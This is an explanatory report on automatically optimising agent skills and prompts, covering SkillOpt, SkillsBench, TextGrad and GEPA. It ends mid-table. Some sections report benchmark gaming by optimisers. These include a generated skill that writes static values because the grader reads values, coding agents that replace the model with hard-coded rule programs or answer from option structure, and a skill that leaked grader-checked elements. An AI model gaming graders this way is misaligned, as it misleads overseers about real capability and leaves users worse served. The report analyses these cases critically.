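# Automatic optimisation of agent skills and prompts: how it works, what it gains and how it goes wrong

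## What is an agent skill, and what does it mean to optimise one?

An agent skill is a text file of instructions that a language model reads before or during a task. A skill for spreadsheet work might name the software library to use, warn that headers are not always in the first row and list what to check before saving the file. Many skills come from people who write down how they do a job. To optimise a skill automatically, researchers have a second language model do the writing. It studies how the first model performs with the current file and rewrites part of it. The new version replaces the old one only if a measured score goes up.

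A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a workbook or run a program. Engineers therefore wrap it in a harness, which is software that sends the model the task and a list of tools, carries out each tool call the model writes, returns the result as text and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses. A model running inside a harness is an agent. As Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

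In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide a harness into four parts that an engineer can edit: code that assembles and trims what the model sees, code that limits turns and breaks loops, code that translates the model's output into commands, and code that checks the work before the agent stops. They report that when the same model runs in different production harnesses, its typical failures depend on the harness's design. The number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it uses per solved task can differ tenfold.

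### The SKILL.md file

A skill is a folder that needs only one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires the file to start with a name field of at most 64 characters and a description field of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body text below these fields has no format restrictions. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates.

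The agent reads a skill in stages. At start-up the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece. If a request matches a description, the model reads the whole body of SKILL.md into its context, the text it has in view. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens. Everything else stays on disk until the agent needs it. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives the example of a user who wants the text of a PDF extracted and summarised. Claude matches the request to a PDF skill, reads the body and leaves the separate form-filling guide unopened because the job involves no form-filling. When a skill comes with a script, the agent can run it and take in only the output, so the code uses no tokens.

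If a skill's description is vague, its body may therefore never reach the model, however good it is. Optimisation experiments can avoid this problem by giving the model the skill directly. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, which introduced the optimiser SkillOpt, paste the skill into the model's standing instructions in their chat experiments. Those scores measure how much the body helps once the model has it, not whether a model would have opened it from among dozens of installed skills.

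Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire, and ends with the hope that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. On 18 December the company published the format as an open standard for any vendor's agents. The next day, the blogger Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified" and noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of adopters. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for Codex.

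In October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms have adopted it, with 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, traces the last two figures to a single public registry, skills.sh. They presumably leave out companies' private libraries, and they don't measure how many of the skills help.

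### Why people edit the text and leave the model alone

The more familiar way to adapt a model to a kind of work is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Yang and colleagues look for an alternative because companies that sell access to closed models often do not let customers change the weights, and because fine-tuning open models is expensive. Because a skill is text, a person can also read it, delete a bad rule and copy the file into another product.

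A written skill is probably not the most powerful way to steer a model with fixed weights. *SoftSkill* (2026) replaced the written skill with a short block of trained vectors, which are lists of numbers like those a model uses to represent words internally. On question answering, 32 such vectors beat the long written skill they started from. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, training the vectors raised the number of solved games from 44 to 91 out of 134. Replacing the trained vectors with the nearest ordinary tokens returned the model to its behaviour before training, so the gain had no equivalent in words. However, nobody can proofread such a block, and it works only in the model it was trained for and only where the operator can feed vectors in directly. Text skills work through any provider's normal interface.

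### The objective

Write M for the target model, the one that does the tasks and whose weights stay fixed. Write h for the harness, x for a task and s for the skill. Yang and colleagues describe one attempt as

(τ, r) = h(M, x, s), with 0 ≤ r ≤ 1.

Running M in the harness h on the task x with the skill s yields a rollout τ, which is the record of every message, tool call and result, and a score r. On many benchmarks r is simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The aim is the skill with the highest value of

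J(s) = E[r],

where E stands for the average over all tasks of the kind in question, including those nobody has seen yet, and over repeated attempts at each task. The repeated attempts belong in the definition because a model with the same skill can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task: it passes three runs out of three only about 42% of the time. M and h are the same for every candidate, so a true difference in J between two skills comes from the skills.

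Nobody can compute J(s), since most of the tasks it covers do not exist yet. Optimisers work with an estimate, the mean score on n tasks:

Ĵ(s) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

The scores come from a grader. It can be a program that compares the result with a known answer, a second language model that applies a written rubric, or a person, though a person is too slow for a process that scores hundreds of attempts. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they reject valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. Model graders are more flexible but less repeatable. It also matters whether the grader checks what the agent says or what it did, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Sometimes the grader is wrong about what a person would want. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in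 the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Because Ĵ is only an estimate, researchers divide the tasks into three sets. The optimiser may freely study the training set, including rollouts, errors and scores. The validation set (called the "selection" or "dev" set in some papers) decides whether an edited skill replaces the current one, and the optimiser should see only how much the score rose or fell. Researchers don't use the test set until the skill is final. They need it because the winner's lead over many other candidates on the validation set is partly luck, so its validation score tends to be too high. In their ALFWorld runs, Yang and colleagues used 39 training tasks, 140 validation tasks and 134 test tasks.

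Papers do not always keep these roles apart, and their labels can mislead. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model edits its own harness using "held-in" tasks, whose rollouts feed the edits, and "held-out" tasks, whose rollouts stay hidden. The method accepts an edit if neither pass rate falls and at least one rises. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5's held-out pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. But the held-out scores helped decide which edits were kept, so 61.9% is a validation score in the sense used here and probably somewhat overestimates performance on new tasks. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) instead gives the optimiser one training set to use as it likes, and a separate evaluator scores the finished agent on test tasks that the optimiser never had.

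### The loop, on a bakery's spreadsheet

Nearly all the optimisers share one loop, which an invented example can illustrate. A bakery keeps its orders in a workbook, with products and quantities on one sheet and prices on another, and the task is to fill in the "Total" column. The other tasks in the set are similar requests for other workbooks. The run starts from a one-line seed skill, "Use Python to edit the workbook, then save it."

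1. **Run.** The target model attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill, and the harness stores the rollouts.
2. **Score.** The grader opens each saved workbook and compares the cells with the correct values. Twenty-two of the 40 pass.
3. **Diagnose.** The optimiser model reads the rollouts. In 11 of the 18 failures the target model wrote a formula into each cell. Excel would calculate the result on opening the file, but the grader reads only stored values, and for these cells it finds none.
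4. **Edit.** The optimiser model adds a rule to the skill: calculate the totals in Python and write the resulting numbers into the cells.
5. **Accept or reject.** The target model attempts 20 validation tasks. It passed 11 with the old skill and passes 15 with the new one, so the new skill replaces the old.

Then the loop starts again. Suppose in the second round the optimiser model adds a rule to delete empty rows after one odd failure, and the validation score drops from 15 to 13. The loop discards the rule and keeps the skill from the first round. When the budget runs out, the researchers run the remaining skill on the test set and report that score.

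The third step usually works on many rollouts at once because, as Shah and Kathrotia explain, a single failed attempt mixes chance slips, such as a mistyped command, with faults that will recur. An optimiser that reflects on one failure at a time tends to fill the file with rules against one-off mistakes. SkillOpt limits how many edits one round may make, while TextGrad and GEPA, two earlier prompt optimisers, rely on detailed written criticism of the failures.

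The bakery rule is close to a real one. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of workbook-editing tasks, the skill that SkillOpt produced instructs the model to "write evaluated static values across the full requested target range", even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader reads cell values. This rule suits the benchmark and would raise the score, but it would leave a bakery worse off if it expects its totals to change with the price of flour.

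### From prompts to whole agents

The same loop can optimise other parts of the agent as well as its skill. The approaches differ mainly in how much of the agent the optimiser can change.

| What the optimiser may change | What stays fixed | A possible edit for the bakery task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the instruction sent with each task | Model and harness | Ask for every total to two decimal places |
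| Skill: the instructions the agent loads, in some systems with scripts | Model and the rest of the harness | Add the rule to write numbers in place of formulas |
| Harness: tools, control loop and checks, often with prompts and skill | Model | Add code that reopens the saved file and sends the model back if a total is blank |
| The whole agent, including whether it calls the model | Tasks and grader | Write a short program that does the sums with no model |

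The first two rows overlap, because a skill, once loaded, is text in the model's context like any other prompt. They differ mostly in how they are used. A skill is a document that remains after the task ends and can move between agents, whereas prompt optimisers usually tune the instructions inside one program.

Optimising something further down the table, such as the harness, can bring larger gains. In the experiments of *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a pared-down optimiser, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.662 on SpreadsheetBench with an optimised skill and 0.765 with an optimised harness and no skill. Using both gave 0.776, so adding the skill to the better harness raised the score by only about 0.01. SpreadsheetBench seems to be a favourable case for harness optimisation, because on most of the six datasets in the study the existing harness was already good enough or optimising it changed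 very little.

Tsui and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia tested the setting in the last row of the table. They gave coding agents a target agent, a training set and a budget of $5, $10 or $25, and let them edit the target's skill, prompts, tools and code. On ALFWorld, almost every run ended with an ordinary program that chose household actions by fixed rules and never called the model. Average test accuracy was 0.998. In the notation above, the result was a program written for one benchmark, in which h(M, x, s) no longer depended on M. On LiveMath, a set of five-choice questions about theorems, most runs answered some questions from the structure of the answer options alone and called the model only for the rest. The researchers concede that such solutions raise the score without making the agent better in general. An optimiser that can edit only the text of a skill cannot remove the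 model in this way, because the target model still has to attempt every task.

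## How much do hand-written skills help, and can a model improve them without a score?

An optimisation run uses hundreds of scored rollouts, so its skill has to beat two alternatives that need fewer. A person who knows the work can write the skill, and Yang and colleagues include human-written skills among the baselines for SkillOpt. Or a model can write a skill or polish an existing one without anyone measuring the result.

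### What expert skills add

Much of the evidence on hand-written skills comes from the benchmark *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each task has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment) with the data files, a program that grades the result as pass or fail, and one or more skills for that kind of work. Volunteers submitted 322 tasks and reviewers accepted 86. The rules forbade skills from containing the file names, constants or exact commands that would solve the task.

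Li and colleagues ran 84 of the tasks without a skill and again with the supplied skills, which they call curated. Across seven combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding. Every combination gained at least 13 points. Gains varied much more by field, from 4.5 points in software engineering, where models have already learned most of the procedures, to 51.9 in healthcare. But *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that healthcare has only two tasks.

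The same critique notes that the volunteers wrote the skills alongside their own tasks, so every skill fits its task unusually well. One task asks the agent to compare hedge funds' regulatory filings from two quarters. In a later release of the benchmark, no model passed this task without the skill, and 68.5% of attempts passed with it. The skill explains where the regulator keeps the filings and how to read them, and it includes a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same two quarters as in the task. *SkillsBench Review* suggests treating the 16.2 points as an upper bound, which seems right for anyone using a skill written for a different task.

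The skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on agent skills, puts the worst drop at 39.3 points, in a case where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting guidance. For the later release, Li and colleagues compared rollouts with and without the skill on tasks that got worse. Some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed. Others replaced a better approach that the model would have chosen on its own, or sent it to a tool it could not debug. Length also seems to matter. Tasks whose skill texts were in the shorter half gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest texts gained 0.7.

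That release has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. The average gain is 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The two gains are similar, but pass rates from different releases are not comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts only 79 tasks shared between this release and an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have changed.

Hand-written skills also helped in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), where agents tried to improve on published machine-learning results in 20 scientific benchmarks. The researchers' skills raised the mean improvement from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex with GPT-5.4.

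### When the agent has to find the skill

In ordinary use nobody hands the agent the right file. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 public skills from open-source repositories and built a search tool for them. They then ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under progressively less helpful conditions, three times per task. The pass rates, in percent, were:

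| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| A search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| A search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skill | 35.4 | 20.5 |

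Claude lost much of the skills' benefit even when it didn't have to search for them. When the curated skills were available but optional, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were added. Searching reduced the benefit further because even the best search method put only about two thirds of the right skills in its top five results. When the curated skills were removed, Claude loaded at least one skill in only 16% of runs.

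The remaining 3-point advantage over no skill is about eight runs out of 252. Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models do worse with retrieved skills than with none, but the evidence is weak because the gap is only about two runs for Qwen and five for Kimi K2.5. It is safer to conclude that general-purpose public skills did little for any of the three models on these tasks.

Agents may not follow a skill even after loading it. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) found that agents told to use a skill still skipped some of its steps.

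### Skills that models write for themselves

In SkillsBench's third condition, the model first wrote down the procedures it thought it would need, then started the task. The five of seven combinations that supported this test had an average pass rate of 21.0%, 1.3 points lower than with no skill. According to Li and colleagues, the models tended to write generic advice, such as recommending a data-processing library without naming the functions to call. On specialised work, they often didn't notice gaps in their knowledge.

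In the later release, one session wrote skills using Anthropic's skill-creator, which is itself a skill for writing skills, and a fresh session then attempted the task. All three combinations tested did worse than with no skill, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Bad content doesn't explain all of that loss, because in 10 of 12 rollouts that the researchers examined from Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the generated skill. The clearest success was a kind of leak, since the writing session had worked inside the task's own container and its skill listed the page elements that the grader checks.

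Other researchers found the same ordering in their own run. *Skill∞* (2026) reports 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% with self-written skills.

A model that starts from relevant text does better. Liu and colleagues let the agent read the skills it had retrieved, attempt the task, judge its own answer without seeing the grader and then write a new skill for the real attempt. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. Without them, it went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that refinement amplifies the quality of the starting skills and adds little knowledge of its own. Refinement can also lower the pass rate. Kimi K2.5's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because the model misjudged which skills were useful.

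### Thirty rounds of rewriting

The agent in that experiment tried the task, but people often just give a model a skill and tell it to improve the text. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this request on expert skills in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave a model the skill, a one-sentence description of its topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the text. The model saw no tasks, results or judgements. Each round's output became the input for the next, for thirty rounds, and then the same model used the resulting skill.

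All six models ended up scoring lower on SkillsBench. The average loss was 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty, when individual losses ranged from 10.3 to 23.0 points. The loss after one rewrite matters most in practice, because few people would rewrite a file thirty times. Five of the six models already scored lower at that point. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the whole benchmark 16 times with each version of the skills and scored lower with the rewritten ones every time, so chance does not explain the decline.

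Guo and colleagues also used two sets of questions that a model answers in a single response, with the skill in its prompt. On LogicBench, a set of logic puzzles, thirty rewrites lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the level without a skill. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that models scored without a skill. They did not run SkillsBench without skills, so it is unclear whether the rewritten files there were still better than no skill.

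They attribute this to each rewrite pulling the text towards what the model would have written anyway, which they call the model's prior. To sample it, they had each model write ten skills from the topic sentence alone. They split every expert skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs or blocks of code, and had a language model check which of the ten self-written skills stated the same thing as each item. After thirty rounds of rewriting, 84.2% of the items found in all ten self-written skills were still there, against 23.1% of those found in none. In a skill for the bakery's workbooks, advice to check the output before saving would probably survive, but a warning that one supplier's sheet lists prices per dozen probably wouldn't.

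This pattern could still be harmless if the vanished items were dead weight. So Guo and colleagues put them back. They took the skills from round thirty, removed any garbled versions of lost items and restored the originals in groups. The average pass rates, in percent, were:

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
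| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Restored: lost items the model sometimes writes itself | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Restored: lost items only the expert supplied | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Restored: all lost items | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the expert-only items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the others. The comparison is a little uneven because rewriting had removed more of the expert-only items, so restoring them put more items back. To control for quantity, a separate test deleted the same number of words, about a quarter of the body, from the original skills in each condition. Deleting expert-only items lowered the score by 4.6 points, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6. That test was small, with two models and one run per task, but its results agree with the first comparison. Restoring all the items still left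 the SkillsBench score more than 4 points below the original, so the rewrites probably did some harm beyond dropping items.

Having a different model rewrite the skills would not have helped much. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol each used the skills the other had rewritten, both still did worse than with the originals.

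Guo and colleagues did find one way to improve a skill without feedback. Their method, SkillDiff, leaves the skill's wording unchanged, but tags the items that none of the ten self-written skills contains and adds a note asking the agent to include them in its plan as written. Pass rates on SkillsBench rose for all six models, by 4.8 points on average. The smallest gain, 1.1 points, amounts to one task out of 87.

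### Collapse, and feedback short of a score

A file of lessons can also lose most of its content in a single rewrite. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a method that has the model rewrite the whole file after each task. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps such as email, the file had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60 and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without a file. The researchers call this context collapse. This is one case study of one method, but the risk exists wherever a model has to reproduce a long document in full to change one line.

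Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores lessons as separate numbered entries, the model proposes only additions or small changes, and ordinary code merges them. This protects the existing text from compression, but ACE still needs feedback to judge whether a new entry is any good, and its gains depended on the kind of feedback. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% with access to correct answers, and to 57.2% when the only feedback was whether its code ran. On FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial documents, it gained 7.6 points with correct answers and 0.4 without them. When ACE updated its entries after every FiNER question without access to the answers, accuracy fell 3.4 points below the starting level.

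Repeated rewriting is therefore not harmful in itself. *SynAct* (2026) reports little sign of accumulating damage over ten rounds in which an agent retried its training tasks under the latest rule before each revision. In one setting the gain grew from 11.4 points after the first round to 20.6 after the sixth. Unlike in the thirty-round experiment, each revision responded to something that had happened in a task. A model that reads only the skill cannot tell which odd-looking lines an expert added from experience, so it may delete them as clutter.

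A gate that tests each rewrite on real tasks should catch many such deletions, and a reasonably large validation set would often reveal a loss of 7 points in one round. None of these studies tested this by adding a gate after every round while keeping the same expert skills and rewriting models. Guo and colleagues leave open how much feedback a loop would need to keep the expert's knowledge. A gate can also only catch the loss of knowledge that its tasks test. If none of the bakery's 20 validation workbooks includes the supplier who prices by the dozen, the optimiser can delete the warning about that supplier without changing the score.

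## How do TextGrad and GEPA turn written criticism into better prompts?

When Guo and colleagues had models rewrite skills without any results to learn from, the skills mostly got worse. Early prompt optimisers gave the model results only as scores. TextGrad and GEPA also give it a written account of what went wrong, which researchers call a textual gradient.

### Searching by score alone

The simplest search has a model write many candidate instructions, scores each on a set of tasks and keeps the best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) automated this as APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE's instructions equalled or beat those of human annotators on all 24 tasks of one benchmark and on 17 of 21 tasks from another. To search further, APE asks the model to reword a good instruction without changing its meaning. The model isn't told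 why some rewordings score higher than others, so each attempt is a guess.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. OPRO shows the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for better ones. It then scores the new prompts, adds them to the list and repeats. The best prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by up to 50% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) ran the procedure for 100 rounds with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and with Google's Gemini Pro. According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), the results showed that OPRO depends strongly on the model and that smaller models have trouble using a long history.

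A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that asks a model for the cause. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 labelled examples and collects the errors. It shows a model four errors at a time and asks for reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Each reason is called a "gradient". In two further requests, the model edits the prompt to fix the problem and then paraphrases the result. ProTeGi scores a sample of the new prompts, keeps the best four and starts again from those.

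The criticism can be apt, but it can also go badly wrong. A prompt for spotting lies in political statements included the instruction to judge from the context, and the model missed a false claim by a senator. The criticism was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases, and the new prompt mentioned them. Another prompt was for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round an AI system's safety rules. With it, the model failed to flag a user who asked about child grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the rewritten prompt was for detecting messages about child grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi uses the scores to weed out edits like this.

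On four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and beat rewording without criticism by 3.9%. These figures use the best-scoring prompt in each method's final group, apparently chosen by its score on the test examples themselves, so every method's score is probably a little high. When Pryzant and colleagues ran each method 12 times with fewer evaluations per prompt, ProTeGi beat rewording by 1 to 5 points of accuracy, depending on the task.

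### TextGrad: passing criticism backwards

ProTeGi edits one prompt, but many AI systems contain several. One model call might plan a search and another write the answer, and a mistake in either could make the answer wrong. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for such systems. The work was published in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025).

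TextGrad copies the way engineers train neural networks. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input and calculates, for every weight, how a small change would alter the loss. Those values make up the gradient. TextGrad keeps this structure and replaces the numbers with text:

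1. **Forward pass.** The system runs as usual, and TextGrad records every piece of text as a variable in a graph: the prompt, the question, the answer. Each variable has a short description of its role and links to the variables that produced it. The user marks which ones may change. Normally the prompt may and the question may not.
2. **Loss.** Something evaluates the answer. It can be a model that writes a critique, a set of software tests or a check against the known answer.
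3. **Backward pass.** A feedback model reads the evaluation and writes a criticism of the answer. It then reads that criticism together with the original exchange and writes a criticism of the prompt. In a longer system it carries on until every changeable variable has one.
4. **Update.** Another model call receives the prompt and its criticism and returns a new prompt, which takes the old one's place.

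With M for the target model, the same steps in notation are:

answer = M(prompt + question)

L = evaluation of the answer

∂L/∂answer = criticism of the answer, given L

∂L/∂prompt = criticism of the prompt, given the exchange and ∂L/∂answer

new prompt = Update(prompt, ∂L/∂prompt)

TextGrad uses symbols from calculus, but the right side of each ∂ line is a paragraph written by a model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the gradient as a metaphor.

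TextGrad keeps criticism separate from rewriting. It instructs the feedback model not to propose a new version, and it tells the updating model that the feedback may be noisy. If a variable feeds into several later steps, it collects criticism from each of them. When TextGrad processes several questions at once, it concatenates the criticisms and gives them all to the updating model. The user can add fixed constraints, such as the format of the last line, and can let the updating model see earlier versions of the prompt.

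TextGrad can also improve a single answer, a piece of code or the design of a drug molecule. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, three rounds of criticism per question and a majority vote raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 55%. This process doesn't use the correct answers or produce a reusable prompt, so it has little in common with optimising a skill.

### One prompt through a full iteration

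In the prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the target model and the stronger GPT-4o to write the criticism and the new prompts. One task was counting objects, and its seed prompt told the model to think step by step and put the number on the last line.

One question in the paper's appendix lists seven kinds of vegetable, with three yams and one of each of the others, and asks for the total number of vegetables. The target model wrote a numbered list with seven entries, noted beside the fourth that there were three yams, and answered 7 instead of 9. The grader compares the last number in the reply with the correct answer, so this attempt fails.

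The feedback model attributed the failure to the prompt, which did not include an instruction to write out the calculation. It suggested adding instructions to state each quantity and the sum, and to verify the intermediate steps. The updating model then wrote a new prompt based on the old one, the exchange about the vegetables and these two suggestions. In the actual experiment, each iteration used three questions, so the updating model had three sets of criticism to combine.

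After each iteration, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the new prompt on the 100 validation questions and kept it only if it scored higher than the previous iteration's prompt. After 12 iterations, the prompt told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the values from the list and double-check the count. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

The idea behind SkillOpt's gate predates 2026. ProTeGi and APE already chose prompts by score, and TextGrad's prompt experiments rejected updates that failed to raise a validation score. But TextGrad's gate is more a part of those experiments than of the method itself. The paper's sample code for prompt optimisation overwrites the prompt at every iteration with no validation step, so anyone who copied it would have no protection against bad edits.

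The other two tasks gained less: accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words alphabetically and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. On both, TextGrad only tied with an optimiser from the DSPy library that adds eight worked examples to the prompt without changing the instruction. On counting, TextGrad beat it by 7 points.

### Longer chains

All three of those tasks involve a single prompt and a single answer, so they hardly test the backward pass through a larger system. Later papers describe several problems in larger systems. For example, the bakery's agent might use one model call to read prices from the workbook and another to compute the totals. If a total is wrong, the second prompt may be at fault, or the first call may have misread a price. *TextResNet* (2026) points out that TextGrad's backward pass handles both possible faults in one flat conversation, so a criticism of the second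 prompt may blend them. The first prompt then gets vague advice, and the second may get a rule against a mistake that the first call made.

*Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two problems that arise as the chain grows. If every step adds its comments, the criticism eventually becomes too long for the model's context. If the steps summarise it to keep it short, the specifics disappear and the earliest prompts receive advice too general to use. These problems resemble exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks, where the problem is the gradients' numerical size. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, also reports the objection, from work on a follow-up method called GASO, that TextGrad criticises each input to a step separately and neglects how the inputs interact.

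### GEPA: reflecting on small batches

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) does without the backward pass. One model reads the full record of a few attempts and decides for itself which instructions were to blame. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that a model can learn much more from such a record than from a bare score. The optimiser keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at first holds only the seed, and repeats five steps:

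1. **Choose a parent.** GEPA picks one prompt from the pool.
2. **Run a small batch.** The target model attempts a few training tasks with it, and GEPA stores the rollouts. The grader returns a score and, where possible, text, such as a compiler's error message or the requirements that the answer failed to meet.
3. **Reflect.** The optimiser model reads the prompt, the rollouts, the scores and the grader's text, works out what went right or wrong, and writes a new prompt. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises one per round, in rotation.
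4. **Try again.** The target model attempts the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards the prompt.
5. **Validate.** A prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

GEPA accepts new prompts more readily than TextGrad does. A new prompt only has to beat its parent on a small batch to enter the pool, and it can stay there even if its validation average is below the current best. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

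The reason for keeping such prompts is in the way GEPA chooses parents. Suppose the bakery's pool holds three prompts, which pass or fail on four validation workbooks as follows:

| Prompt | Workbook 1 | Workbook 2 | Workbook 3 | Workbook 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For each workbook, GEPA records which prompts have the top score. C has the top score only where A does too, so GEPA drops C as a possible parent. B has the same average as C but stays because it alone solves workbook 4. A leads on three workbooks and B on two, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. An optimiser that always revised the best prompt would choose A every time and might never discover what B does right.

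Agrawal and colleagues compared rules for choosing which prompt to revise on four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the optimiser unchanged. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points. Keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.1 points, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. About half of GEPA's gain in this test therefore came from its rule for choosing which prompt to revise.

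GEPA can also merge candidates. In a system with several prompts, one line of descent may have improved the search prompt and another the answering prompt, and a merge takes the better version of each. Across six benchmarks, merging raised GEPA's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared merging with reflection and found that, on Qwen, reflection gained about ten times as much validation score per step. On a GPT model, the average merge slightly lowered the score.

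### A real run

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs a short GEPA run on competition-style maths problems with a DeepSeek model. The one-line seed prompt scored 0.859 on the validation set. The first reflection added instructions to give only the boxed result and to prefer exact values to decimals, and the score rose to 0.868. The next successful reflection added a convention for multiple-choice questions and some reminders about particular areas of maths, and the score rose to 0.919. GEPA rejected two other proposals after testing them on the small batch. Another prompt scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it was best on some tasks.

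On the test set, GEPA raised the share of exactly correct answers from 85.2% to 90.8%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A hand-engineered prompt gained 2 points, which chance could easily produce. Much of what GEPA added was about how to write the answer down, which is useful when software has to read the answers but is only a small part of being better at maths.

Reflection can go wrong in the same way as ProTeGi's criticism. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that fails because the purchase button on the web page has temporarily stopped working. No prompt could have prevented this, yet the optimiser model may add an instruction to deal with it. The test on the small batch can reject the new prompt, but only after GEPA has used up the rollouts, and the rejection does not improve the next reflection.

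### Against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two rivals. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method: it changes the model's weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimiser that tunes the instructions and a set of worked examples together. The scores with Qwen3 8B in the February 2026 version of the paper were:

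| Benchmark | No optimisation | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
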